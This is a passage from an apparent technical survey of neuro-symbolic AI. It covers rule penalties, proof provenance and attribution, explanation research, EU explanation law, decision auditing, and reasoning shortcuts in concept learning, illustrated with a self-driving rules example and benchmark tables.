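Defenders of penalties can reply that many useful rules have exceptions, which a network trained with a penalty can still learn from data. Suppose the training images include ambulances at red lights with the label "go", and a penalty with weight λ encourages "stop" at every red light. If g is the probability of "go" on these images, the loss is −log g − λ log(1 − g), which is smallest at g = 1/(1 + λ). The network therefore learns to give "go" a probability of about 0.91 when λ = 0.1 and 0.5 when λ = 1, whereas a hard constraint would force it to 0.

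The blood cell experiment used imperfect rules. The rules alone were a poor guide, since choosing at random among the cell types they allowed was only 17% to 19% accurate. The table compares three networks trained on 12 or 469 cells.

| | Accuracy, 12 cells | Rules satisfied, 12 cells | Accuracy, 469 cells | Rules satisfied, 469 cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 25% | 11% | 84% | 74% |
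| Penalty | 47% | 5% | 83% | 60% |
| Projection | 34% | 91% | 81% | 88% |

With 12 cells, the penalty improved accuracy at least as much as enforcement did, even though its outputs almost never satisfied the rules. With 469 cells, the plain network was slightly more accurate than both. Each figure is an average of only three runs, and accuracy varied by up to 20 points with 12 cells and by 4 to 7 points with 469, so the ranking is uncertain. The projection figures are also lower than the 100% that Pal and Li report elsewhere in the paper for cells without conflicting rules.

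The experiment supports using penalties to help a network learn from imperfect rules, but not to make it obey them, since the penalty-trained network satisfied the rules less often than the plain one at both sizes. A penalty can also let wrong data override a correct rule. If someone had labeled images of pedestrians "go" by mistake, the same formula with λ = 0.1 would teach the network to drive on with a probability of 0.91.

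## Tracing a conclusion to the rules that produced it

To correct a faulty rule, such as one that omits emergency vehicles, an engineer first has to find which rules produced the bad decision. A reasoner can help by recording provenance, meaning which facts and rules support each statement it derives.

### Proof trees

The simplest method adds one step to ordinary derivation. Whenever the program applies a rule, it stores the conclusion with the rule's name and pointers to the entries for the rule's conditions. Following these pointers back from a conclusion gives a proof tree, with the conclusion at the top and facts at the ends of the branches. For the lamp in the electrical installation, the tree runs from the lamp through wires 4, 3 and 5 to the outside supply, with side branches for the switch and the circuit breaker.

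A program that stops looking for proofs of a statement once it finds one stores only that proof, even if there are others. Suppose an image certainly shows a red light and a pedestrian, and there is no emergency. R1, the red-light rule, and R2, the pedestrian rule, both apply, and the trace will contain whichever the program tried first. If that was R1, a reader might wrongly conclude that the car would have gone if the light had been green, when it would still have stopped for the pedestrian.

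Answering such what-if questions takes a record of every proof. For the driving rules, the full record for "stop" is

(R1 × red light × no emergency) + (R2 × pedestrian × no emergency) + (R3 × pedestrian × emergency)

Multiplication combines everything a single proof needs, and addition combines alternative proofs. Without a red light, the first proof fails, but the other two still cover every case with a pedestrian.

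### One record, several calculations

The plus and times signs can stand for operations other than ordinary addition and multiplication. A provenance semiring is a set of tags with one operation for alternatives (+) and one for joint use (×). It includes a tag for "not derivable" and a tag for "needs no support". The operations must obey some of the usual laws of arithmetic, such as a × (b + c) = a × b + a × c. The reasoner attaches a tag to each fact and combines the tags as it applies the rules. With the usual probabilities of 0.7 for a red light, 0.4 for a pedestrian and 0.2 for an emergency, different kinds of tag give different information about "stop".

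| Tags | Operation for alternatives | Operation for joint use | Result for "stop" |
|---|---|---|---|
| True or false, from the rounded concepts | or | and | True |
| Number of proofs, from the rounded concepts | add | multiply | 1 |
| Probability of the best proof | maximum | multiply | 0.56 |
| Probabilities, simply added | add | multiply | 0.96 |
| Logical formulas, counted at the end | or | and | 0.736 |

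The programming language in *Scallop* (2023) works this way. Its discrete, probabilistic and differentiable modes run the same rules and differ only in the tags and the operations on them. Scallop extends the basic semiring with an operation for "not", which R1 needs for "no emergency". It also adds a test that ends recursive derivations once the tags stop changing. Programmers can define their own tags by supplying these components.

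The fourth row adds 0.56, 0.32 and 0.08 for the three rules to get 0.96, which counts the overlap between R1 and R2 twice. The overlap has probability 0.224, and subtracting it gives 0.736. The overlap can't be worked out from these numbers alone, so the last row keeps whole formulas as tags and leaves the counting until the end.

### The proofs that Scallop keeps

The number of proofs can grow very quickly. If a conclusion takes twenty steps and each step can be justified in two ways, there are 2²⁰ proofs, or more than a million. To limit this growth, Scallop can keep only the k most probable proofs of each derived statement. In *Neuro-Symbolic Frameworks*, Sinha, Premsri and colleagues (2026) consider Scallop more time-efficient than DeepProbLog, partly because the language underlying DeepProbLog requires an exhaustive search.

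A short list of likely proofs is often what a reader wants, but a proof's absence from the list doesn't mean that no such proof exists. With k = 2, the record for "stop" would lack the proof through R3, and an auditor who consulted it to see whether any rule stops the car during an emergency would wrongly conclude that none does. (The same omission biases the gradient when the system is trained on these proofs.)

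Discarding proofs early can also put irrelevant facts in the trace. Suppose one rule says there is a hazard if there is a red light (probability 0.5) or a pedestrian (probability 0.4), and another makes the car sound its horn if there is a hazard and a pedestrian. A pedestrian alone satisfies both conditions for the horn, so the best proof has a probability of 0.4. With k = 1, however, the program has already discarded the pedestrian as a reason for "hazard", so its only proof for the horn uses both the red light and the pedestrian and has a probability of 0.2.

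Other systems reduce computation by not storing proofs. Marra and colleagues give the example of DPNL, the exact search over partial assignments. If its search for "stop" ended at the concept "pedestrian", a log would contain that concept but not the rule that made it decisive, because the rule program returns only whether the output is settled.

### Dividing a probability among the rules

A full record contains exactly the rules that can produce a conclusion. People often also want to know how much of the 0.736 is due to R1. Probability theory doesn't determine this, because in the 0.224 where R1 and R2 both produce the conclusion, either would have been enough. Any answer needs a convention for dividing the 0.224 between them, and several are reasonable.

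| Convention | R1 | R2 | R3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit the first rule that applies, in the order R1, R2, R3 | 0.560 | 0.096 | 0.080 | 0.736 |
| Credit the first rule that applies, in the order R2, R1, R3 | 0.336 | 0.320 | 0.080 | 0.736 |
| Split each overlap equally | 0.448 | 0.208 | 0.080 | 0.736 |
| Drop in the probability of "stop" if the rule is deleted | 0.336 | 0.096 | 0.080 | 0.512 |

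The equal split is the Shapley value, a standard method from game theory that averages what a rule adds over every order in which the rules could be introduced. It treats the rules evenly, but the result depends on how they are written. If the rule base contained a second copy of R1, three rules would share the overlap and R2's credit would fall from 0.208 to 0.171, although the car would behave as before.

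The last convention suits an engineer who is thinking of deleting a rule. Its total is below 0.736 because if only R1 or only R2 is deleted, the other rule still covers the overlap. For a passenger who asks why the car stopped, it may be better to list the proofs with their separate probabilities and mention the overlap, instead of dividing the probability.

### What a relaxed system can offer

A relaxed system can report the degree to which each rule's conditions hold and how strongly the result responds to each rule. A common estimate of a rule's contribution, called a gradient attribution, multiplies the rule's value by the derivative of the result with respect to that value. The table gives these attributions for the three driving rules in each fuzzy logic.

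| | R1 | R2 | R3 | Value of "stop" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.350 | 0.130 | 0.024 | 0.725 |
| Gödel | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.7 |

The inputs and rules are the same throughout, so the differences come only from the formulas. In product logic and, for these inputs, Łukasiewicz logic, each rule's attribution equals the amount "stop" would drop if that rule were deleted. This isn't true in Gödel logic, where the whole value is attributed to R1, but deleting R1 would only lower it from 0.7 to 0.4 because R2 would then determine the value. The attribution and the drop can differ because a derivative describes the effect of a small change, and deleting a rule is a large change.

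The product figures describe the arithmetic accurately, since all three rules entered the sum, but they don't describe a derivation, because R2 and R3 can never apply together. The problem is worse in large rule bases. If a hundred rules for "stop" each have a value of 0.01, product logic gives "stop" a value of 0.63. The car stops, but each rule has the same tiny attribution, so none stands out as the reason. The value of 0.63 would be right if the hundred rules described independent dangers, but if they all depended on a single concept with a probability of 0.01, the exact count would be 0.01.

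These figures mean even less if the rules served only as a training signal. In a Logic Tensor Network that scores "stop" directly from the image, "pedestrian implies stop" might have a satisfaction of 0.91, with both scores at 0.9. The two scores agree with the rule, but the network might have scored "stop" highly because of the brake lights ahead, without using the pedestrian. An image with no pedestrian would satisfy the rule even better, whatever the car did. One reason Marra and colleagues give for keeping the symbolic part explicit, instead of folding it into a training loss, is that people can then inspect how the predicted concepts led to the result.

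Even systems with explicit rules differ in the record they can provide of how they reached a conclusion. Sinha and colleagues classify DeepProbLog and Scallop as deductive, so each conclusion has proofs. They describe DomiKnowS as treating knowledge mostly as constraints. A system can report whether each constraint was satisfied or violated, but the constraints don't form a chain of steps toward the answer. PyReason, a library that applies rules to network outputs, can produce an explanation trace directly.

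### MYCIN and the reasons behind the rules

Supporters of symbolic AI often treat a readable trace as an explanation. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2021) argue in *A Critical Review of Inductive Logic Programming Techniques for Explainable AI* that learned rules make a classifier transparent and comprehensible because people can inspect them. Researchers had already tested a similar idea with MYCIN, a 1970s Stanford program that used hand-written rules to help physicians identify infections and choose antibiotics.

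MYCIN asked the physician for facts as it needed them. A physician who typed WHY saw the rule the program was trying to apply, and typing WHY again showed the goal that rule served. Typing HOW showed the rules behind a conclusion. In a driving program built the same way, WHY would show R1 if the program had just asked whether there was an emergency, and HOW would show R1 after it concluded "stop".

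William Clancey, who tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students, described the limits of these answers in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1983). One rule withholds the antibiotic tetracycline from children under eight. The drug binds to calcium in growing teeth and stains them, but the rule doesn't include this reason. MYCIN could apply the rule correctly without it, but a physician needs it to judge when to make an exception, for instance if a child has a life-threatening infection and no other drug is available.

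Clancey also found that some conditions had purposes that nobody had written down. One rule checks that the patient is over 17 before it checks for alcoholism. The age condition keeps the program from asking whether a small child is an alcoholic, but a student who learned the rule from a trace could easily mistake it for a medical finding.

The driving rules have the same gap. A trace through R3 shows that the car stops for a pedestrian during an emergency, but not why an emergency vehicle may ignore a red light and not a pedestrian. Presumably, the reason is that the driver can check that the crossing is clear before running a red light, while driving on would hit the pedestrian. Engineers can record the reason for each rule in a comment, along with the law the rule comes from. But the reasoner doesn't use the comment, so nothing ensures that it stays correct when someone edits the rule.

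### Proofs too long to read

A trace also has to be short enough to read. In *Solving and Verifying the Boolean Pythagorean Triples Problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (2016), Heule, Kullmann and Marek settled whether the positive whole numbers can be colored red or blue so that a, b and c are never all the same color when a² + b² = c². For example, 3, 4 and 5 cannot all be the same color, because 3² + 4² = 5². The paper gives a coloring that works for the numbers from 1 to 7,824 and proves that none exists for 1 to 7,825.

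The proof of impossibility takes up about 200 terabytes. Each step follows by a simple rule that a small program can check, and a checker has verified the proof. Reading it at a million characters a day would take more than 500,000 years, and the reader would learn that every attempt fails but find no general reason why 7,825 is the limit. The other half of the result is much easier to check, because anyone can test every triple in the coloring of the first 7,824 numbers.

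So a complete trace can give readers excellent reasons to believe a conclusion without helping them understand it. Marra and colleagues call neuro-symbolic models interpretable by design only if the complexity of the symbolic reasoning is bounded and the neural and symbolic parts give the concepts the same meaning. The driving rules easily meet the first condition. A circuit with a million nodes, like the one for adding three-digit numbers, is too complex to meet it, although a program could still extract a short proof for a particular sum.

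### Do rules help people predict or correct a system?

In *Evaluating XAI*, van der Waa and colleagues (2021) tested rule explanations in a simulated decision about insulin doses for people with diabetes. Participants received advice with a rule-based explanation, an explanation by similar examples, or no explanation. The rules slightly improved people's understanding of which factor had determined the advice. However, neither explanation led to better decisions, and both seemed to persuade people to follow the advice even when it was wrong. The researchers suggest that the explanations covered only the details of one decision and not the underlying reasons, which is close to Clancey's complaint.

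*Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2021) suggests that whether learned rules help people depends mainly on the rules' length and complexity. People learned simple two-player games, some with the help of rules that a program had learned. Those given rules simple enough to carry out in their heads played better than people who learned alone, while those given rules too complex for that played worse. An earlier experiment, *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018), found that people could correctly apply a learned definition of a relation even when they couldn't work it out from examples.

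*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) measured prediction more directly by asking people to predict a model's output before and after seeing explanations. Very few of the methods tested clearly improved people's predictions, and if-then rules were not among them. Those rules approximated a neural network's behavior from the outside, so a reader could apply a rule perfectly and still mispredict the model. A proof trace doesn't have this problem in the symbolic step.

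The evidence on correcting a system is more encouraging but less direct. In *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (2015), Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues let people see and edit the reasons behind a text classifier's decisions. These participants understood the system 52% better than those with a conventional version and corrected its mistakes up to twice as efficiently. The evidence is less direct because the reasons were words with adjustable weights rather than rules. But the benefit seems to have come from being able to act on the explanation, which a proof trace also allows. Marra and colleagues note that a person who spots a wrong concept in a trace can correct it, rerun the rules and possibly use the correction for further training.

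None of these experiments used a proof trace from a neuro-symbolic system. Their results support using short rules that people can apply or edit, but provide little evidence that showing a rule next to a decision helps people notice when the decision is wrong.

### What European law requires

People may also have a legal right to an explanation. The leading European case began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) recounts that the customer wanted to know how Dun & Bradstreet Austria had made the assessment. The EU Court of Justice decided the case, C-203/22, under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on February 27, 2025.

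The Court held that the firm must explain to the customer "the procedure and principles actually applied", clearly enough to show which of the customer's data it used in the assessment and how. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and must allow the customer to challenge the decision. Handing over the algorithm or describing every computational step is not enough. The Court suggested that it could be appropriate to explain how far different personal data would have changed the result. If a firm considers part of the explanation a trade secret, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see.

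Suppose a bank refuses loans to applicants who earn less than €2,000 a month and have missed a payment in the past year. A neural network reads the bank statements to detect missed payments. The bank refuses an applicant who earns €1,900, and the trace contains the rule, the income and the network's output, "missed payment". The bank could tell the applicant that another €100 a month would have changed the result. This explanation meets much of the Court's test because it reveals the principle the bank applied and gives the applicant something to challenge.

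The trace has no information about the entry that led the network to find a missed payment. The network might have mistaken a refund for a returned payment, and the applicant could contest this only after learning which entry was responsible. The bank would therefore need to explain the network's reading separately. A raw trace with hundreds of steps would also be inadequate, because the Court ruled out that kind of disclosure.

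If the bank had used the rule only as a penalty in training, it could not truthfully name the rule as the procedure it "actually applied". It could still change the income, rerun the network and report whether the answer changed, as anyone operating a system that accepts new inputs can. The law therefore does not require explicit rules, but they let the bank calculate the exact income at which the answer changes instead of searching for it.

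Some researchers doubt that technical explanations help applicants much. SmarterArticles reports that a legal scholar in Poland argues they amount to a "regulatory fiction", and that researchers in Germany found the most popular explanation methods cannot reveal whether a decision was wrong. A rule trace does better in one respect, because the applicant can object to the rule itself. Someone still has to check the recorded facts against the applicant's own documents.

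Since November 20, 2026, the EU's revised consumer credit directive has given consumers a further right when a lender's assessment involves automated processing. They can request human intervention, an explanation of the logic and risks, and a review of the decision. The GDPR right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, but the Court interpreted this broadly in 2023. It held that a credit score can itself be the decision if the lender relies on it heavily enough.

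### When Article 86 applies

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to explanations from deployers, the organizations that use an AI system. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page, the right covers decisions that rely on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, have legal or similarly significant effects, and, in the affected person's view, harm their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, so in many credit cases the GDPR or the credit directive may apply instead.

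European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) gives August 2, 2026 as the Act's general date of application. Shortly before that date, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed some of the rules. The text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, defers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III until December 2, 2027 for Annex III systems. Article 86, in Chapter IX, isn't among the deferred provisions, so on its wording it has applied since August 2, 2026.

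It is less clear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. It covers only high-risk systems, and FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that the deferred sections include the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. A deployer could therefore argue that no Annex III system is legally high-risk before December 2027. The amended Article 111 supports this argument by exempting most high-risk systems already in use before the deferred rules apply, unless their design changes significantly afterward. An applicant could reply that the legislators named three sections to postpone and did not include Article 86. Until a court or the Commission settles the point, a deployer that relies on the later date is taking a legal risk.

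A rule trace would cover only part of what Article 86 requires. It can supply the main elements of a decision that the system made by rules. The system's role in the procedure also depends on people, such as a loan officer who could overrule it, and the deployer has to document that separately.

### Replaying a decision

To check a past decision, an auditor needs to run the reasoning again and get the same result. Suppose the car stops if the exact count is above 0.7, and it once stopped with a count of 0.736. The auditor needs the version of the rules, the concept values, the threshold, and the version and settings of the solver. In this example, a mistake in any one of them can reverse the decision.

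| What the auditor uses | Result | Decision on replay |
|---|---|---|
| The original rules, values, threshold and solver | 0.736 | Stop |
| An older rule base without R3 | 0.656 | Go |
| A newer extractor, which gives the red light 0.6 instead of 0.7 | 0.688 | Go |
| A threshold of 0.75 | 0.736 | Go |
| A solver that keeps only the two most probable proofs | 0.656 | Go |

The log must store the concept values exactly as the rules received them, because a rounded label such as "red light: yes" could have come from 0.51 or 0.99. It should also distinguish concepts the extractor reported as false from those it never reported, because the closed-world assumption treats both as false. Reproducing the values also requires the original image and the exact network weights.

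Approximate solvers need more log entries. If a method draws random samples, the log should include the random seed, because the run can't be repeated without it. A search with a time limit, such as ApproxDPNL, may get further on a faster computer and return a different probability, so the log should include the bounds when the search stopped.

With a complete log, the auditor can also change one value at a time and recompute the count. Setting the red-light probability to 0 lowers the count to 0.40, and setting the pedestrian probability to 0 lowers it to 0.56. The car goes in both cases. Setting the emergency probability to 0 raises the count to 0.82, and the car still stops. The decision therefore depended on both the red light and the pedestrian, and the auditor should compare those two readings with the image first.

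## Correct reasoning from wrongly learned concepts

An auditor who compares a trace with the image may find a single misreading, such as a red jacket taken for a traffic light, but training can also give a concept the wrong meaning on every image. In a reasoning shortcut, a system's outputs are correct and comply with the rules but rest on concepts with the wrong meaning. Marconato and colleagues link the problem to how these systems are usually trained, with labels for the final decisions but not for the concepts, because labeling every concept in every image is expensive.

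### A shortcut in the driving rules

Suppose engineers train the extractor on ordinary trips, with only the labels "stop" and "go". The car takes its emergency status from the siren switch, which is off on every trip. The extractor learns to output "red light" for both red lights and pedestrians, and it never outputs "pedestrian".

| Actual scene | Reported concepts | Ordinary trip | Emergency call |
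|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | None | Go (right) | Go (right) |
| Red light only | Red light | Stop (right) | Go (right) |
| Pedestrian only | Red light | Stop (right) | Go (wrong) |
| Both | Red light | Stop (right) | Go (wrong) |

The car makes no mistakes until its first emergency call. R1 requires that there is no emergency, so it no longer applies. R2 and R3 don't apply either, because they require a pedestrian and the network never reports one. The car therefore drives at the person on the street.

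Each time the car stopped for a pedestrian at a green light, the trace listed a red light, no emergency, and R1. The derivation of "stop" was valid, but there was no red light. Enforcing the rules or computing the probability exactly would not have helped, because both take the reported concepts as given. Marconato and colleagues point out that formal verification has the same weakness. A proof that the car always stops for pedestrians is worth little if it relies on the network's own concept of a pedestrian.

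They also note that shortcuts don't harm a user who only needs correct decisions under unchanged conditions. Shortcuts cause harm when someone reuses the concepts with other rules or relies on the explanation.

### Why decision labels cannot settle what a concept means

The training loss compares the car's decision with the label, so the concepts affect the loss only through the decision. If two ways of reporting concepts lead to the same decision on every training image, they have the same loss, which gives gradient descent no basis for favoring the correct one. More images of the same kind don't help. Statisticians call a quantity unidentifiable if even unlimited data cannot determine it.

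Let g be the true combination of concepts in a scene, α(g) the combination the network reports, and β(g) the decision that the rules give for g. The network fits the training data perfectly if

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data.

The function α(g) = g, which reports every scene correctly, always satisfies this condition. Any other α that satisfies it is a shortcut, and Marconato and colleagues measure a task's risk by counting its shortcuts.

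The driving task without emergencies has four scenes. "Go" is correct only for the empty one, so the network must classify that scene as empty. It can classify each of the other three as a red light, a pedestrian or both, and the car will still stop. That gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 assignments, of which one is correct and 26 are shortcuts. In general, M combinations that share a label multiply the number of assignments by Mᴹ, so ten combinations with the same label allow ten billion assignments.

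In this driving example, the rules are correct, the labels contain no errors, and the training images cover all four scenes. Marconato and colleagues name four factors that determine the number of shortcuts: the rules, the training data, the loss and the class of networks.

| What changes | Shortcuts left |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 26 |
| Rules: the output also names the reasons for stopping | 0 |
| Data: every scene also appears with the siren on | 3 |
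| Loss: the network must be able to redraw the scene from its concepts | 5 |
| Networks: one detector sees only the traffic light, another only the street | 0 |

With the new rules, each of the four scenes has a different output, so each output allows only one combination. The training labels would also have to include the reasons.

Emergency trips distinguish a red light from a pedestrian, since only the pedestrian makes an ambulance stop. The three remaining shortcuts mislabel the light when a pedestrian is present. They never change a decision under R1 to R3, but a trace could still include a red light that isn't there. So shortcuts can remain even when the training data contain all eight combinations of the three concepts.

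The redrawing requirement rules out any assignment that gives two different scenes the same name. There are still 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways to assign the three names to the three "stop" scenes, and five of these are wrong, including one that swaps "red light" and "pedestrian" throughout.

Separate detectors leave no shortcuts because a detector that sees only the traffic light cannot respond to a pedestrian. Separate processing also explains why DeepProbLog could learn digits from sums alone. Its program used one network to read each image separately, so two images of the same digit with the sum 8 must both be fours. Using separate detectors on a dashcam image, however, requires first locating the traffic light and the people, and Marconato and colleagues warn that the tools for this also make errors.

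### Label accuracy and concept accuracy in benchmarks

The test collection rsbench contains tasks for measuring this problem. In two of them, MNIST-Half and MNIST-EvenOdd, a model must add two handwritten digits, but only some pairs of digits appear in training. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025) shows how such a restriction allows a shortcut. If the only training pairs are 0 with 6 and 2 with 8, a network can classify the first pair as two threes and the second as two fives and still get both sums right.

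BDD-OIA is a driving task with real dashcam images. The system predicts which actions are allowed, and the concepts are the reasons, such as a red light or an obstacle. *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) reports both label and concept scores for systems including DeepProbLog and a network trained with the semantic loss, the penalty based on an exact count. The BDD-OIA scores are F1 scores, which combine missed detections and false alarms into one number out of 100.

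| Task | System | Labels | Concepts | Labels on unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-Half | DeepProbLog | 98.2% | 42.8% | 5.8% |
| MNIST-Half | Semantic loss | 99.6% | 42.9% | 0.5% |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | DeepProbLog | 70.8% | 0.4% | 7.3% |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | Semantic loss | 97.4% | 0.3% | 0.05% |
| BDD-OIA | DeepProbLog | 63.7 | 10.4 | – |

The semantic-loss network on MNIST-EvenOdd is the clearest case. Its sums were almost always right, but it recognized fewer digits than random guessing would. The systems were also very confident in their misreadings. DeepProbLog's calibration error for concepts, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, was 81 points on this task.

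These tasks are designed to allow shortcuts, so the figures do not show how common the problem is in practice. BDD-OIA is more realistic but harder to interpret, because a concept score of 10.4 could partly reflect rare or barely visible objects, and the label score is also far from perfect.

### SATNet and the leaked digits

SATNet seemed to show that a system could learn concepts and rules together. It relaxes a logical satisfiability problem into a continuous one and learns the rules from examples. In experiments reported in 2019, it solved 63.2% of Visual Sudoku puzzles, apparently without labels for the individual digit images.

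Chang, Flokas and colleagues (2020) found otherwise in *Assessing SATNet's Ability to Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem*. The training target for each puzzle was the completed board, which includes the digits shown in the images, so the digit network received the correct label for every image it read. When the researchers removed these leaked labels, accuracy fell to 0%.

Unlike the system in the driving example, SATNet got both its concepts and its answers wrong. An ordinary accuracy test would have exposed the failure if the labels had not leaked. A system that learns its own rules can also learn wrong concepts and still answer correctly, as ∂ILP did when it read every digit n as 9 − n and reversed the rule to match. Marconato and colleagues call such cases joint reasoning shortcuts and note that they can vastly outnumber ordinary reasoning shortcuts.

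### Does the choice of inference change the risk?

Exact and relaxed systems agree whenever every concept is 0 or 1. A shortcut that assigns only these values therefore leads to the same decisions in both, so a fuzzy system can learn the same 26 shortcuts in the driving task as an exact one. Andolfi and Giunchiglia measured concept accuracy for several kinds of system without any remedy for shortcuts. In Kand-Logic, another rsbench task, the system must decide whether colored shapes form a pattern.

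| System | How it uses the rules | MNIST-EvenOdd | Kand-Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | Exact count | 8% | 39% |
| Semantic loss | Exact count as a penalty | 8% | 35% |
| Logic Tensor Networks | Fuzzy formulas | 13% | 36% |
| CCN+ | Hard constraint on the output | 3% | – |

Results on MNIST-EvenOdd varied by 7 to 12 points between runs, so the table is not evidence for preferring either kind of inference. One system is built so that its outputs always obey the rules, and even it learned the wrong digits.

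Relaxed and exact inference can differ when the network is unsure. If it gives "red light" and "pedestrian" a value of 0.5 each in every scene labeled "stop", Łukasiewicz logic treats "a red light or a pedestrian" as fully true, and training has no error left to correct. Exact inference over independent concepts gives the same statement a probability below 1, so training continues. A relaxation can therefore add shortcuts that exact inference doesn't have.

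A theorem also supports using exact probabilities. Marconato and colleagues explain that if a task has no shortcuts with definite concepts, an exact system that fits the labels perfectly must have learned the right concepts. The theorem assumes unlimited data and that each image determines its concepts. It does not apply to tasks like the driving example, where such shortcuts exist.

### Doubts that independent concepts cannot express

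When the data don't determine a concept's meaning, the network's probabilities could at least reflect that uncertainty. In the driving task without emergencies, it might give an image of a pedestrian a 0.5 probability of "only a red light" and 0.5 of "only a pedestrian". The car should stop in either case, so the decision can still be certain.

A network that reports independent probabilities cannot express this doubt. If it gives each concept a probability of 0.5, it also implies a 0.25 probability that neither is present, which lowers the probability of "stop" to 0.75. Training on the label "stop" penalizes any value below 1. If the two concepts have probabilities r and p, the probability of "stop" is 1 − (1 − r)(1 − p), which reaches 1 only if r or p is 1. Training therefore pushes the network to become certain of at least one concept, which may be the wrong one.

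van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, prove a general version of this result. For each scene, list the combinations that the possible assignments allow the network to report. An independent model can spread its belief over all of them only if some concepts are the same throughout the list and the others take every possible combination of values. The list for a pedestrian in the task without emergencies fails this test. It contains "only a red light", "only a pedestrian" and "both", but not "neither". Once the training data include emergency trips, the list shrinks to "only a pedestrian" and "both". The pedestrian is then certain and only the light is in doubt, which an independent model can express.

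Another experiment used pairs of images showing 0 or 1, where the label indicates only whether the digits differ. Reading every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 therefore never changes the label. An independent model learned to predict the labels in all 20 training runs, but in 11 of them it had swapped the digits. Another network gave a probability to each of the four possible pairs and was trained to spread probability evenly over the pairs that fit the label. It gave the two possible readings about 0.5 each and still predicted the labels correctly.

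Faronius and Dos Martires (2025) argued in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI* that earlier work on this problem used an untypical setting and that more expressive models also tend toward unjustified certainty. In their test, where the label was 0 only when both images showed a 1, the independent model learned the digits but a more expressive model did not. They also pointed out that DeepProbLog can express dependent concepts. In the driving program, for example, a programmer could add a hidden coin toss that decides whether the reason for stopping is a red light or a pedestrian.

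In their reply, van Krieken and colleagues point out that this test contains no shortcuts. A pair labeled 0 can only be two ones, which teaches the network to recognize a 1, and the mixed pairs then teach it to recognize a 0. They accept that a programmer can add hidden facts but say that people rarely do, especially on benchmarks with fixed programs. The proof therefore applies to common systems as people build them but, as Marra and colleagues conclude, does not establish a limit on neuro-symbolic AI in general.

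The objection about expressive models is still partly right. With the usual training, one network that reads the digits in sequence identified 99.9% of them correctly on the task without shortcuts, but had a calibration error of 55 points on the task with a shortcut. Training it to spread its probability more widely cut that error to 10 points but lowered its accuracy on the task without shortcuts to 88.8%. An engineer would have to know in advance whether a task has shortcuts to choose the better training method.

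### Neurosymbolic diffusion models

Neurosymbolic diffusion models avoid the independence assumption by filling in the concepts step by step. Every concept starts out hidden. At each step, the network predicts the hidden concepts from the image and the concepts already revealed, then reveals some of them. For the image of a pedestrian, it might first set "red light" to true with a probability of 0.5. If "red light" is true, it can then predict "no pedestrian", and if it is false, "pedestrian". Repeated runs then divide evenly between the two explanations, and the car stops in every run.

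Predictions within a step are still independent, so the method can reuse existing techniques for exact counting. To answer a question, the system draws several complete sets of concepts, applies the rules to each, and returns the most common result. On 30×30 Warcraft maps, it predicted 97.4% of the routes correctly, compared with 93.7% for I-MLE.

On MNIST-Half, the method raised concept accuracy from about 43% to between 71% and 79%, depending on the version. On MNIST-EvenOdd, the version that needs a compiled circuit for the rules reached 20% concept accuracy and cut the calibration error from 81 points to 2.6. The version without a circuit identified 0.4% of the digits, no more than DeepProbLog.

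Most of the benefit is therefore in more accurate estimates of the model's uncertainty. Even the better version got only 0.02% of the unfamiliar MNIST-EvenOdd sums right, so a user would know not to trust the predicted digits but would still not know the correct ones.

### What the remedies cost and achieve

Labeling the concepts is the most direct way to address the problem, but in the worst case someone has to label every combination of them, because an expressive network can learn the labeled combinations correctly and still misread the rest. Vision-language models can supply labels cheaply, though Marconato and colleagues warn that these models sometimes get even basic concepts wrong.

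Prototypes need far fewer labels. The network turns each image into a vector and assigns the image to the concept whose labeled examples have the closest average vector. Unlabeled images still train the network through the rules, but their vectors have to stay near the right examples. Andolfi and Giunchiglia compared this approach with other remedies on MNIST-EvenOdd. The table gives F1 scores for the concepts, where 1 is perfect.

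| Remedy | Extra labels | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Redraw the image from the concepts | None | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Encourage varied concept predictions | None | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.55 |
| Label two digits | Every 4 and 9 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| The previous three together | Every 4 and 9 | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.95 |
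| Prototypes | Ten images | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

Labeling every 4 and 9 did little on its own, while ten images used as prototypes nearly solved the problem. The prototypes themselves contributed to this result, since DeepProbLog recognized 97% of the digits with them but 64% when the same ten images and more than 150 altered copies were used to pretrain an ordinary network. The table also shows that a remedy's effect can depend on the kind of inference, since encouraging varied predictions helped only the fuzzy system.

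Prototypes work less well when concepts lack labeled examples or the images are complex. On Kand-Logic, DeepProbLog's concept score fell from 0.94 to 0.65 when one concept had no labeled example, and to 0.42 when two had none. On BDD-OIA, labeling 21 concepts in each of 126 images raised the score only from 0.08 to 0.16. Scores varied by about 0.14 between runs, so even this gain is uncertain. The method assumes that images of the same concept form a cluster, which is easier to achieve with a centered digit than with a pedestrian somewhere in a street scene.

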